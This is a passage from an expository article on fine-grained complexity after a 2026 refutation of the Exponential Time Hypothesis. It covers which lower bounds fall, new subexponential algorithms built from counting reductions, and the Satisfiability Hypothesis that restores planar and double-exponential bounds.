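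Size-constrained SNP also allows a condition on the number of members of a relation. Independent Set has this form: there is a set S of at least k vertices such that no two vertices in S are adjacent. Impagliazzo and his coauthors showed that every problem in SNP or size-constrained SNP has a SERF reduction to 3-SAT when the problem's parameter is the number of possible members of the relations. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* names Vertex Cover, Independent Set and k-Set Cover as problems that the refutation makes solvable in subexponential time for this reason.

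### From 3-SAT to Independent Set and Vertex Cover

For Independent Set, a direct construction is simpler than the general theorem. The construction takes a graph with n vertices and a target size k, and it has five steps.

1. Create a variable x_v for each vertex v, meaning that v is in the set. For each edge uv, add the clause (¬x_u or ¬x_v).
2. Add up the x_v with a Boolean circuit shaped like a balanced tree. It adds the variables in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. Level j performs about n/2^j additions of j-bit numbers. Since the sum of j/2^j over all j is 2, this comes to at most about 2n one-bit additions. Each takes five logic gates, for a total of about 10n.
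3. Compare the total with k, which takes O(log n) more gates.
4. Give each gate's output its own variable and describe the gate in clauses. For example, z = (x and y) becomes (¬z or x), (¬z or y) and (z or ¬x or ¬y). A final clause requires the comparison to come out true.
5. Run the new algorithm on the resulting 3-CNF formula. It has O(n) variables, so the running time is 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)).

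*Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (Chen, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) proves the size bound for the circuit and explains why the circuit does not count the vertices one after another. Doing so would mean storing a running total of about log n bits after each vertex, and the resulting n log n variables would be too many. A dense graph causes no difficulty, because edges add clauses but no variables. The values of the x_v determine the value of every gate, so each independent set corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment. The algorithm therefore also counts the independent sets of each size.

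Vertex Cover can be solved in the same time as Independent Set, since the vertices outside a largest independent set form a smallest vertex cover. The ETH-based lower bounds that excluded 2^(o(n)) algorithms for Independent Set, Vertex Cover and 3-Coloring are false.

For Vertex Cover, ETH also excluded 2^(o(k)) time, up to a polynomial factor, where k is the size of the cover. This bound is also false, because a polynomial-time procedure shrinks the graph to at most 2k vertices. It assigns each vertex v a number x_v between 0 and 1, minimizing the sum of these numbers subject to x_u + x_v ≥ 1 for every edge uv. In 1975 Nemhauser and Trotter proved that some optimal solution uses only the values 0, 1/2 and 1, and that some minimum vertex cover contains every vertex with value 1 and no vertex with value 0.

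The procedure puts the vertices with value 1 into the cover and discards those with value 0. Let p be the number of vertices with value 1 and q the number with value 1/2. Every vertex cover also satisfies the constraints on the x_v, so it has at least p + q/2 vertices. If p + q/2 exceeds k, the answer is no. Otherwise q ≤ 2(k − p) ≤ 2k, and the algorithm for Vertex Cover solves the problem on the remaining graph of q vertices in 2^(o(k)) time. Earlier work had only lowered the base of the exponential, from 2 for simple branching to below 1.28.

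### Clauses with many literals

A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbor in it. This definition is not in SNP form, because "has a neighbor in the set" needs an existential quantifier after the universal one. In a formula, the condition for each vertex is a clause with one literal for the vertex and one for each neighbor, so a clause can have up to n literals. The standard way to split a clause of width w into three-literal clauses adds w − 3 variables, which adds up to on the order of n² variables over all vertices of a dense graph.

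Because the new algorithms can count, Chen and colleagues can handle h long clauses C₁, …, C_h with only h − 1 extra variables and two calls to the counting algorithm. They use a chain of values z₀, z₁, …, z_h, with z₀ fixed to 0. For each literal in C_j, they add two three-literal clauses requiring z_(j−1) = z_j whenever that literal is true. One call uses the formula with z_h = 0, and the other uses the formula with z_h = 1.

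If an assignment makes every C_j true, all the z's must be equal, so it extends to exactly one solution of the formula with z_h = 0 and to no solution of the other. If some C_j is false, no constraint links z_(j−1) to z_j. Flipping all the z's from z_j onward then turns every solution of one formula into a solution of the other, so the assignment contributes equally to both counts. The difference between the two counts is therefore the number of assignments that satisfy all the clauses. Dominating Set needs only n long clauses, so it too has a 2^(o(n)) algorithm.

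Chen and colleagues apply this to Exact-One Hitting Set, one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Given a family of subsets of r elements, the task is to select elements so that each subset contains exactly one of them. For the subsets {1,2} and {2,3}, the two formulas have six and four solutions. The difference of two is the number of valid selections, which are {2} and {1,3}.

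The family can contain far more than r subsets, but each condition is a linear equation in r variables, so some set of at most r + 1 equations implies all the others. The construction therefore needs at most 2r variables, and the problem can be solved in 2^(o(r)) time. The best previous algorithms took 1.1674^r time to decide whether a selection exists and 1.1995^r time to count the selections.

### Traveling Salesman and Subset Sum

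Paturi pointed out in his 2018 lecture that every problem in NP reduces to Circuit-SAT without increasing its natural parameter. Circuit-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some input makes a given Boolean circuit output true. The new algorithms do not help with Circuit-SAT in general, because translating a circuit into a 3-CNF formula adds a variable for each gate. They therefore speed up a problem only if a small circuit can check its solutions.

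Subset Sum asks whether some of n given integers add up to a target. The standard algorithm splits the integers into two halves, lists the 2^(n/2) possible sums of each half, sorts both lists and looks for a matching pair. A circuit that adds n b-bit numbers has on the order of nb gates, and the formula built from it has on the order of nb variables. Dynamic programming already solves the problem in 2^b time, up to a polynomial factor, so the hard instances have b proportional to n and their formulas have on the order of n² variables. Chen and colleagues show that O(n) variables are enough to add numbers that are polynomially bounded in n, but Subset Sum with such small numbers was already solvable in polynomial time.

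The usual algorithm for the Traveling Salesman Problem computes, for every set of cities and every choice of final city in the set, the shortest route that visits the set and ends at that city. This takes about 2^n time. There are (n−1)! ways to order the cities after the first, and the logarithm of this number is about n log n. A formula with a separate satisfying assignment for each tour therefore needs about n log n variables.

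*The CNF Encoding Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2026) studies such a formula for Hamiltonian Cycle. Its input variables list the vertices in the order of the cycle, with about log n bits each. For a graph with |E| edges, the paper lowers the number of clauses from about |E| log n to √(n|E|), up to logarithmic factors. But the n log n input variables alone are too many for the new algorithms.

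The refutation therefore gives no new algorithms for Traveling Salesman or Subset Sum, as Computational Complexity noted. ETH had excluded 2^(o(n)) algorithms for both, and these lower bounds are now unsupported.

### Problems that require a connected solution

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* describes the obstacle for problems such as Connected Dominating Set, where the goal is to find a small dominating set whose vertices form a connected graph. The natural encoding describes a tree that connects the chosen vertices. One chosen vertex is the root, and each of the others stores the number of a neighboring chosen vertex, its parent, which takes about log n bits per vertex. To prevent cycles, each vertex can also store its distance from the root, which must be one more than its parent's. With 1,024 vertices, the parents and distances take 20 bits per vertex, or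 20,480 variables, compared with 1,024 for the choice of vertices.

The general theorem about SNP does not help either. If a condition of the form "for all z₁, …, z_q" holds for a structure, it still holds after some elements are deleted. Connectivity lacks this property, since deleting the middle vertex of a three-vertex path disconnects the other two.

The paper therefore solves these problems by random sampling instead. Its algorithm for Connected Dominating Set draws a random set X of vertices, in the hope that X is part of a solution, and then tries to complete it. Completing X takes about 2^T time, where T is the number of vertices that X does not dominate plus the number of connected pieces of X. T is easy to compute beforehand, so the algorithm tries to complete X only when T is small. It runs in 1.6991^n time, compared with 1.8139^n for the best earlier algorithm. For Connected Vertex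 Cover, the same approach lowers the time from 1.7088^n to 1.6444^n.

Cut&Count, a technique from 2011, replaces the parent pointers with a parity argument. It fixes a vertex r that the solution must contain and counts the ways to color each chosen vertex black or white so that r is black and adjacent chosen vertices have the same color. If the chosen vertices form c connected pieces, there are 2^(c−1) such colorings, because every piece except the one containing r can have either color. This number is 1 if the chosen set is connected, and it is even otherwise. The total number of colored solutions is therefore odd exactly when the number of connected solutions is odd.

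The algorithm checks only whether the number of colored solutions is odd, so it would miss an even number of connected solutions. To prevent this, it gives each vertex a random weight between 1 and 2n. With probability at least 1/2, exactly one connected solution of the desired size has the lowest weight. The algorithm counts the colored solutions for each possible weight and accepts if any count is odd. The formula needs two variables per vertex to describe the choice and the color. The sums that check size and weight need O(n) more variables, and the long clauses for domination need another n − 1.

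Connected Dominating Set and Connected Vertex Cover thus have randomized 2^(o(n)) algorithms, so the ETH-based lower bounds for both problems are false for randomized algorithms. The obstacle to the natural encoding is still real. Chen and colleagues cite a manuscript of 29 October 2026 on a randomized subexponential search for connected dominating sets, which also uses parity and a linear number of variables.

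Counting also works for some problems that forbid cycles. A feedback vertex set is a set of vertices whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. *Counting Feedback Vertex Sets of All Sizes in Subexponential Time, Conditionally* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives an algorithm that counts these sets in 2^(O(n(log log n)²/√log n)) time on every graph. The result depends on a theorem about tensor networks from the appendix of OpenAI's paper. The best previous algorithm for finding a smallest feedback vertex set took 1.6297^n time.

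Wu and Wang use an algebraic identity in which the contributions of edge sets with cycles cancel. The identity is too slow to evaluate on dense graphs, so they first make the graph sparse. Removing a solution leaves a forest, which has fewer edges than vertices, so only a few of the remaining vertices have many remaining neighbors. The algorithm guesses those few. For any other vertex with many neighbors, it either removes the vertex or keeps it, guesses which of its neighbors remain, and removes the rest.

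For graphs with at most (log n)^C edges per vertex, for any constant C, Wu and Wang also count Hamiltonian cycles and the trees that connect a given set of vertices. Both take 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) time. Finding a subexponential algorithm for counting Hamiltonian cycles in dense graphs is still an open problem, since the sparsification argument for forests does not apply there.

### A count of superseded running times

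*Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (Gaspers, 2026) provides a way to measure how far the refutation's effects extend. It proves that every n-vertex graph with maximum degree at most three has pathwidth at most about 0.1398n, improving the previous bound of n/6. The proof gives neighboring vertices similar random labels and processes the vertices in label order, so each bag contains mainly the vertices above the current label that have a neighbor below it. Many algorithms take time exponential in the pathwidth, so narrower decompositions make them faster.

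Gaspers sorted the new running times by whether the refutation supersedes them. It supersedes seventeen, twelve using exponential space and five using polynomial space. The paper lists another 45 bounds in exponential space and three in polynomial space as unaffected. The table gives examples from both groups, without lower-order terms. In Max (r,2)-CSP, each variable takes one of r values, and the goal is to maximize the total score of m constraints on pairs of variables.

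| Problem | Previous time | Gaspers's time | Time after the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting dominating sets | 1.5002^n | 1.4815^n | 2^(o(n)) |
| Counting independent sets | 1.2330^n | 1.2287^n | 2^(o(n)) |
| Max 2-SAT with m two-literal clauses | 2^(m/6.321) | 2^(m/6.857) | 2^(o(m)) |
| Chromatic Number, polynomial space | 2.2356^n | 2.2341^n | 2^(n+o(n)) |
| Max (r,2)-CSP | r^(13m/75) | r^(7m/48) | unchanged |
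| Max (r,2)-CSP, polynomial space | r^(9m/50) | r^(0.17587m) | unchanged |

The algorithm for Chromatic Number speeds up only a little because it must still count the independent sets inside each of the 2^n sets of vertices, even though each count now takes 2^(o(n)) time. Max (r,2)-CSP does not benefit because it allows arbitrary real scores, and adding long numbers takes many gates, as in Subset Sum. For the same reason, the 1.4214^n bound still stands for Traveling Salesman on graphs in which each vertex has at most four neighbors.

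Counting arguments have since reduced the group of unaffected algorithms. Gaspers had classified a 1.2600^n algorithm for Feedback Vertex Set on graphs of maximum degree four and a 1.1312^n algorithm for Hamiltonian Cycle on graphs of maximum degree three as unaffected, because no SERF reduction from either problem to 3-SAT was known. Wu and Wang supersede both algorithms by applying the tensor-network theorem directly, without such a reduction.

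All these comparisons are asymptotic. Like the new satisfiability algorithms, Gaspers's algorithm for computing the path decompositions has guarantees only for enormous inputs. Its analysis assumes at least 2^(2^40) vertices.

### Clauses of unlimited width

SETH concerned k-SAT for fixed k. Cygan and his coauthors also proposed a weaker conjecture, that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves CNF-SAT with clauses of any width in 2^((1−ε)n)·m^(O(1)) time. Brunner and colleagues note that the factor m^(O(1)) is essential. A formula on n variables can have exponentially many different clauses, so reading it could otherwise take longer than the bound allows. SETH implied this conjecture, but the conjecture does not imply SETH and remains open.

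The chain construction for long clauses settles part of the question. It turns a formula with m long clauses into two formulas with n + m − 1 variables, so CNF-SAT with O(n) clauses of any width now has a 2^(o(n)) algorithm. The construction stops helping when m reaches about n√log n/log log n, so any family of formulas that confirms the conjecture must have at least about that many clauses.

For k-CNF formulas, the sparsification lemma would reduce the number of clauses to Cn, but C depends on k and, in the known proofs, grows faster than exponentially with k. The proof repeatedly replaces long clauses with shorter ones, and it must allow for more clauses at each possible length. When clauses can contain all n variables, the resulting limit is too large to be useful. Brunner and colleagues point out that without a suitable sparsification lemma, the conjecture cannot take over ETH's role,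 because reductions from formulas with too many clauses give only weak lower bounds.

The corresponding bounds for Hitting Set and Set Splitting are also open. In Hitting Set, the goal is to find a small selection of elements that contains at least one element of each set in a family. In Set Splitting, the goal is to divide n elements into two parts so that no set lies entirely in one part. Cygan and his coauthors proved that SETH is equivalent to matching lower bounds for both problems when each set has at most k elements. Those bounds are false, because the conditions can be written as clauses of bounded width. When the sets can have any size, no known algorithm solves either problem in (2−ε)^n time for a constant ε > 0. The linear algebra that works for Exact-One Hitting Set does not apply, since "at least one" is an inequality, and a few inequalities need not imply the rest.

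## Planar graph problems and the return to a 1990 hypothesis

A graph is planar if it can be drawn on a flat surface without edges crossing. Many NP-hard problems remain NP-hard on planar graphs but become much faster to solve. Bonnet (2025), in *Fine-Grained Complexity*, lists Independent Set, Vertex Cover, Dominating Set, 3-Coloring, Feedback Vertex Set and Hamiltonian Cycle among the problems with 2^(O(√n)) algorithms on planar graphs with n vertices. ETH implied that all of them need 2^(Ω(√n)) time, where Ω(√n) means at least a constant times √n.

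The proof of this lower bound starts from a reduction that David Lichtenstein published in 1982. The input to Planar 3-SAT is a 3-CNF formula that can be drawn without crossings, with a point for each variable and each clause and a line from each clause to each of its variables. To make an arbitrary formula planar, Lichtenstein replaces each crossing with a planar formula of nine variables and 18 clauses. Its variables a₁ and a₂ are at opposite ends of one line, and b₁ and b₂ are at opposite ends of the other. The formula forces a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂, so both values pass through the crossing unchanged.

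A formula with m clauses is drawn with up to 3m straight lines, and two lines cross at most once, so the drawing has O(m²) crossings (up to 44,850 for 100 clauses). Further reductions from Planar 3-SAT to the graph problems increase the size by only a constant factor. A formula of size s = n + m therefore becomes a planar graph with N = O(s²) vertices, and a 2^(o(√N)) algorithm for the graph problem would solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(s)) time.

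The October algorithms do not beat these lower bounds. The known formulas for these problems have at least one variable per vertex, so the algorithms' exponent is at least n log log n/√log n, which is far larger than √n. But the old proof no longer supports the bounds, so restoring them requires another hypothesis about 3-SAT.

### The power index

Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a suitable hypothesis in 1990, nine years before ETH. They measured the difficulty of a problem by its power index, the infimum of all α ≥ 0 for which some algorithm solves the problem in O(2^(L^α)) time on inputs of length L. Problems with polynomial-time algorithms have power index 0, because L^c equals 2^(c log L) and log L grows more slowly than any power of L. The planar problems above have power index at most 1/2. CNF-SAT has power index at most 1, because a formula of length L has at most L variables.

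The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) is the conjecture that the power index of CNF-SAT is exactly 1, or equivalently, that no algorithm solves CNF-SAT in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time for any constant ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, define L as the number of variables plus the number of clauses plus the total number of literals.

Constant and logarithmic factors in the exponent do not affect the power index. Running times of 2^L, 2^(L/1000) and 2^(L/√log L) all have power index 1, which is why the new algorithms refute ETH but not SH. SH is also a weaker assumption than ETH. Molter distinguishes three versions of ETH, which differ in whether a single algorithm must achieve every saving and whether one can compute how large the input must be. Even the weakest version implies SH.

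The evidence for SH, like the earlier evidence for ETH, is that nobody has found a fast enough algorithm. This has been less reassuring since October 2026. But refuting SH would take a much larger improvement than refuting ETH did, and the recursive methods that Majdoddin analyzed cannot provide it.

In the first days, most researchers who looked for a replacement weakened ETH directly instead of starting from the 1990 paper. Their weaker hypothesis was that 3-SAT on n variables has no O(2^(n^(1−ε))) algorithm for any constant ε > 0. Scott Aaronson, in a comment on his blog, and Michael Lampis, in an answer on a question-and-answer site for theoretical computer scientists, discussed it on 27 October under the name Weak ETH. Lampis observed that many lower bounds survive under this hypothesis with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Manurangsi (2026), in *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness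 of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph*, proposed the same hypothesis under the name Almost-ETH while revising an older paper that had assumed ETH.

Brunner and colleagues then proved that Weak ETH and SH are equivalent. They recommend the older name, SH, partly because Daniel Lokshtanov used "Weak ETH" in 2017 for a weaker conjecture.

### Why SH and Weak ETH are equivalent

SH is about the length of CNF formulas with clauses of any width, while Weak ETH is about the number of variables in 3-CNF formulas. The proof has one part for each direction.

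Suppose first that Weak ETH is false, so that some algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time. To solve CNF-SAT, we convert the formula to 3-CNF. The conversion combines the w literals of each clause in pairs, using w − 1 "or" gates, and gives each gate's output a new variable. As in the construction for Independent Set, three clauses describe each gate, and one more requires the last gate to output true. A clause with five literals becomes 13 short clauses with four new variables.

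This kind of conversion adds too many variables for Dominating Set, where the time bound is in terms of the number of vertices. The added variables are not a problem here, because L already counts every literal. A CNF formula of length L becomes a 3-CNF formula with O(L) variables and clauses. The supposed algorithm solves that formula in 2^(O(L^(1−ε))) time, so SH is then false too.

For the other direction, suppose that SH is false, so that some algorithm solves 3-SAT with m clauses in, say, 2^(m^0.8) time. This does not immediately contradict Weak ETH, because a formula with n variables can have about n³ clauses, and the resulting bound of about 2^(n^2.4) is worse than brute force. One has to sparsify the formula first, but the usual form of the sparsification lemma is too weak. It produces up to 2^(ηn) formulas for a constant η, and just going through them could take more than 2^(n^0.99)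 steps.

The solution is to let η shrink as n grows. For k-CNF formulas, sparsification with parameter η produces at most 2^(ηn) formulas with n·(k/η)^(O(k)) clauses each. Setting η = n^(−δ) for a small constant δ > 0 gives 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) formulas with O(n^(1+Cδ)) clauses each, where C depends only on k. The list is now short enough, and the number of clauses in each formula is only slightly more than linear.

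For 3-SAT, Manurangsi shows that C = 3 is enough. In the example above, one can choose δ = 0.05 and proceed as follows:

1. Sparsify the formula into 2^(O(n^0.95)) formulas, each with O(n^1.15) clauses.
2. Run the supposed algorithm on each one. Since 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92, each run takes 2^(O(n^0.92)) time.
3. Multiply the number of formulas by the time for each. The total is 2^(O(n^0.95)), which contradicts Weak ETH.

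The power saved drops from 0.2 to 0.05, but any constant saving is enough. The original lemma treats η as a constant, so the proof must also bound the running time of sparsification when η depends on n. Brunner and colleagues check that the algorithm still takes only polynomial time along each branch, because the number of clauses that must share literals before the algorithm branches is polynomial in 1/η.

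Manurangsi gave this argument for 3-SAT, and a group at UC San Diego extended it to k-SAT for every fixed k in a note dated 28 October. Brunner and colleagues added the link to formula length and a counting version. Their results imply that SH is equivalent to the corresponding statement about k-SAT for each fixed k ≥ 3, although the power saved may depend on k.

The equivalence also holds for constraints other than clauses. In 1978 Thomas Schaefer proved that every satisfiability problem whose constraints come from a fixed finite list of Boolean relations is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. One NP-complete example is Positive 1-in-3-SAT, where each constraint requires exactly one of three variables to be true. Brunner and colleagues show that for every NP-complete problem of this type, SH is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves the problem in O(2^(n^(1−ε)))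 time. This gives SH the same kind of support that the class SNP gave ETH, but also makes it fragile in the same way.

The results also hold for randomized algorithms, assuming SH holds for them. The only complication is that a randomized algorithm can err on any of the t formulas that sparsification produces. Repeating each run O(log t) times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error on each formula to 1/(3t), so all t answers are correct with probability at least 2/3.

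### The exponent transfer theorem

The lower bound that SH implies for another problem depends on how much the reduction enlarges the formula, which the blowup exponent b measures. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns every 3-CNF formula of size s = n + m into an instance of the problem with parameter N ≤ s^(b+o(1)), for a constant b > 0. Then, by the exponent transfer theorem of Brunner and colleagues, SH implies that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^(O(N^(1/b−ε)))·L^(O(1)) time for any constant ε > 0, where L is now the length of the instance.

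The proof is a substitution. Suppose such an algorithm exists for some ε < 1/b, and apply it to the instance that the reduction produces. The exponent is then of order at most

N^(1/b−ε) ≤ s^((b+o(1))(1/b−ε)) = s^(1−bε+o(1)).

L is polynomial in s, so the factor L^(O(1)) does not affect the bound, and the algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(O(s^(1−bε+o(1)))) time. Since 1 − bε is a constant below 1, this contradicts SH.

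N can be the number of vertices, the size of the solution, the treewidth or any other parameter. The o(1) term allows the reduction to add polylogarithmic factors. The reduction may also take 2^(O(s^α)) time for a constant α < 1, and a lower bound for Independent Set by rank-width needs this allowance. If a proof chains several reductions, their blowup exponents multiply. The theorem combines the equivalences above with a rule for transferring power indices that Stearns and Hunt had by 1990.

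For Hamiltonian Cycle on planar graphs, b = 2. An algorithm running in 2^(N^0.49) time would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^(O(s^0.98)) time, which SH rules out. More generally, SH rules out 2^(O(N^(1/2−ε))) time for every ε > 0. A 2^(O(√N))-time algorithm exists, so under SH, 1/2 is still the best possible power of N in the exponent.

ETH also excluded smaller improvements that SH allows, such as a running time of 2^(√N/log N). An algorithm that fast would still be surprising, because by the same reduction it would solve 3-SAT in 2^(O(s/log s)) time, while the best known algorithms take 2^(O(s/√log s)). Improving the planar exponent by much more than a factor of √log N would therefore also improve on OpenAI's and Anthropic's results.

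Researchers have already used Weak ETH to bound memory as well as time. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) shows how to deterministically simulate several kinds of t-step computation in memory proportional to about t/√log t. It then uses Weak ETH to argue that methods of this kind cannot save much more memory. If they could decide whether a circuit with S gates is satisfiable in S^(1−ε) memory, the computation would take at most 2^(O(S^(1−ε))) steps, because a longer run would repeat a state and never stop. A 3-CNF formula of size s is a circuit with O(s) gates, so Weak ETH would be false.

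### Old and new bounds compared

The next table applies the theorem to some of the reductions that Brunner and colleagues collected. Each entry in the last two columns is a running time that the hypothesis excludes, up to polynomial factors. The SH entries hold for every constant ε > 0.

| Problem | Size after reduction | Excluded under ETH | Excluded under SH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover on n vertices | O(s) | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) |
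| Planar Hamiltonian Cycle | O(s²) | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))) |
| Planar Vertex Cover with a cover of size k | O(s²) | 2^(o(√k)) | 2^(O(k^(1/2−ε))) |
| Euclidean Traveling Salesman on n points in d dimensions | O(s^(d/(d−1))) | 2^(o(n^(1−1/d))) | 2^(O(n^(1−1/d−ε))) |
| Terrain Guarding | O(s³) | 2^(o(n^(1/3))) | 2^(O(n^(1/3−ε))) |
| Subgraph Isomorphism on forests | O(s log s) | 2^(o(n/log n)) | 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) |
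| Graph Homomorphism | O(s/log s) | 2^(o(n log n)) | 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) |

In Terrain Guarding, the goal is to place as few guards as possible on a jagged line so that they see all of it. In Subgraph Isomorphism, the task is to decide whether one graph contains a copy of another. In Graph Homomorphism, it is to decide whether the vertices of one graph can be mapped to those of another so that every edge maps to an edge.

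The October algorithms make only the Vertex Cover entry in the ETH column false. The other six entries have lost their support but are not refuted, because the new algorithms are too slow to beat them. Under SH, all seven bounds hold in the slightly weaker form shown in the SH column. The theorem also restores bounds for problems on general graphs. The usual reduction from 3-SAT to Hamiltonian Cycle has b = 1, so under SH neither Hamiltonian Cycle nor Traveling Salesman has a 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) algorithm.

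In Euclidean Traveling Salesman, the cities are points in space and distances are straight-line distances. The blowup exponent b depends on the dimension because the reduction has to lay out the formula's connections in space. A d-dimensional box with side r has volume r^d and a cross-section of r^(d−1). For about s connections to pass through it, r must be about s^(1/(d−1)), which makes the volume about s^(d/(d−1)). In the plane this gives b = 2, as for planar graphs. In three dimensions b = 3/2, so SH excludes 2^(O(n^(2/3−ε))) time.

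### Double-exponential bounds

For some problems, the best known running times are double exponential in the parameter, and the change of hypothesis does not weaken the lower bounds. Edge Clique Cover asks whether k cliques can cover every edge of a graph. Given such a cover, one can label each vertex with the set of cliques that contain it. Two vertices with the same nonempty label are adjacent and have the same other neighbors, so they are largely interchangeable. There are only 2^k labels, and simple rules by Gramm and coauthors shrink the graph to at most 2^k vertices. Exhaustive search on the smaller graph then takes double-exponential time in k.

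In *Known algorithms for EDGE CLIQUE COVER are probably optimal* (2012), Cygan, Pilipczuk and Pilipczuk proved that, if ETH holds, no algorithm can decide whether k cliques cover all edges of a graph in 2^(2^(o(k))) time, up to a polynomial factor. They reduced a 3-CNF formula with n variables and m clauses to a graph with O(n + m) vertices and k = O(log n).

The reduction represents an assignment to n variables with very few cliques. It uses a graph with 2^ℓ vertices, one for each ℓ-bit string. Two vertices are adjacent unless their strings differ in every bit. For each position, the vertices with a 0 there form a clique, and so do the vertices with a 1. Adjacent vertices agree in at least one position, so these 2ℓ cliques cover every edge.

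A largest clique in this graph contains exactly one vertex from each of the 2^(ℓ−1) nonadjacent pairs, so it can represent a true or false value for each of 2^(ℓ−1) variables. Every such clique is part of some cover with 2ℓ cliques. With ℓ = 11, covers of 22 cliques can represent every assignment to 1,024 variables. The rest of the construction ensures that a cover of the required size exists only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

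Suppose that an algorithm solves Edge Clique Cover in 2^(2^(o(k))) time. Since k = O(log n), 2^(o(k)) is at most 2^(o(log n)), which equals n^(o(1)). The algorithm would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^(o(1))) time, and the power index of CNF-SAT would be 0 instead of 1. SH excludes this by a wide margin, so the lower bound still holds as stated. The argument does not need sparsification, because the number of clauses affects only the polynomial factor.

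Using 2^k as the parameter N in the exponent transfer theorem gives a more precise statement. If k ≤ c log₂ n, then N ≤ n^c, so b = c and SH excludes 2^(2^(δk)) time for every constant δ < 1/c. Because the bound is double exponential, the loss of ε changes only the range of δ.

Some related results in the same paper never depended on ETH. An algorithm running in 2^(k^(O(1))) time would solve every problem in NP in quasipolynomial time, meaning 2^((log n)^(O(1))). The paper did use ETH to show that no polynomial-time procedure can shrink every instance to size 2^(o(k)). The bound also holds under SH, because exhaustive search on the smaller instance would take only 2^(2^(o(k))) time. The paper also proves the bound from NP ⊄ coNP/poly, a standard assumption that the refutation does not affect.

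*Fixed-Parameter Tractability of the Weighted Edge Clique Partition Problem* (2020) describes a similar ETH-based bound for Bipartite Biclique Cover, the problem of covering the edges of a bipartite graph with k complete bipartite subgraphs. The calculation for Edge Clique Cover applies to any ETH-based bound proved by a reduction from 3-SAT that produces a parameter of O(log n).

### Lost logarithmic factors

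Lower bounds weaken most for problems where a logarithmic factor in the exponent matters. There are n^n ways to map the vertices of one n-vertex graph to those of another, so exhaustive search for Graph Homomorphism takes 2^(O(n log n)) time. ETH implied that this is essentially optimal. SH rules out only 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) time, the same bound as for Vertex Cover.

The reduction from 3-SAT produces graphs with O(s/log s) vertices, so a 2^(O(n)) algorithm for Graph Homomorphism would solve 3-SAT in 2^(O(s/log s)) time. ETH ruled out that running time, but SH allows it. Lampis pointed out this limitation of Weak ETH the day after the refutation. The k×k Clique problem has the same difficulty, which led Szeider to propose a separate hypothesis for it.

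Xiaoyu Li proposed a different remedy on 29 October, in a paper about the consequences for learning theory. Li's hypothesis, which has a constant c > 0 as a parameter, is that no randomized algorithm solves CNF-SAT in 2^(L/(log L)^c) time. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) notes that 3-SAT with O(n) clauses has a 2^(O(n/√log n)) algorithm and that converting CNF to 3-CNF increases the length by only a constant factor, so CNF-SAT has a 2^(O(L/√log L)) algorithm. The hypothesis is therefore false for c < 1/2 and open for c ≥ 1/2. At c = 1/2, reducing the constant in the algorithm's exponent below 1 would refute it.

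For c between 1/2 and 1, Li's hypothesis would recover much of what is lost under SH. For example, it excludes a 2^(O(n)) algorithm for Graph Homomorphism, because s/log s is eventually smaller than any constant fraction of s/(log s)^c. But hypotheses in this range are the most vulnerable to further progress. Majdoddin's limit on the recursive method leaves room for savings larger than √log L, and each increase in the power of the logarithm saved would refute the hypothesis for more values of c. SH is less precise, but it does not require a guess about how far the savings can improve.

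Chen, Rothblum, Tell and Yogev had already used a hypothesis of this form in 2023 to study how to remove randomness from algorithms. They assumed that, for some c > 0, no randomized algorithm decides the truth of quantified Boolean formulas in 2^(L/(log L)^c) time.

### Counting solutions

The counting version of SH, written #SH, is the conjecture that counting the satisfying assignments of CNF formulas also has power index 1. Just as ETH implied #ETH, SH implies #SH, so #SH is the safer assumption.

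Brunner and colleagues prove that #SH is equivalent to the counting version of Weak ETH. Their proof follows the one for SH, with two additional requirements. The conversion to 3-CNF must preserve the number of satisfying assignments, which it does because the original variables determine the output of every gate. Also, no two of the formulas produced by sparsification can share a satisfying assignment, as in OpenAI's algorithm. Dell and coauthors' 2014 version of the sparsification lemma guarantees this by adding O(n) one-literal clauses to each formula.

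The main application is #2SAT, the problem of counting the satisfying assignments of a 2-CNF formula. Deciding whether a 2-CNF formula is satisfiable takes polynomial time, so SH cannot give a lower bound through an ordinary reduction to the decision problem. Counting is much harder, because counts can cancel. For example, a reduction can replace the clause (a or b or c) with a new variable y and the clauses (¬y or ¬a), (¬y or ¬b) and (¬y or ¬c). If the original clause is true, y must be false. If the original clause is false, y can have either value. Counting solutions with y false as +1 and those with y true as −1 therefore gives 1 when the original clause is true and 0 when it is false, even though each new clause has only two literals.

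Bannach, Demaine, Gomez and Hecher gave a reduction that turns a 3-CNF formula F with n variables and m clauses into two 2-CNF formulas G₁ and G₂ of size O(n + m). The number of satisfying assignments of F is the number for G₁ minus the number for G₂. So under #SH, no algorithm solves #2SAT in O(2^((n+m)^(1−ε))) time for any ε > 0, even if each variable occurs only a bounded number of times.

Earlier lower bounds for #2SAT assumed #ETH. Christian Hoffmann proved in 2010 that #2SAT requires 2^(Ω(n/log³ n)) time, and Radu Curticapean's 2015 thesis improved this by ruling out 2^(o(n)) time. The October algorithms count the satisfying assignments of k-CNF formulas for every fixed k, including k = 2, so Curticapean's bound is false. Hoffmann's weaker bound is now unsupported, but no known algorithm beats it.

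### If SH fails

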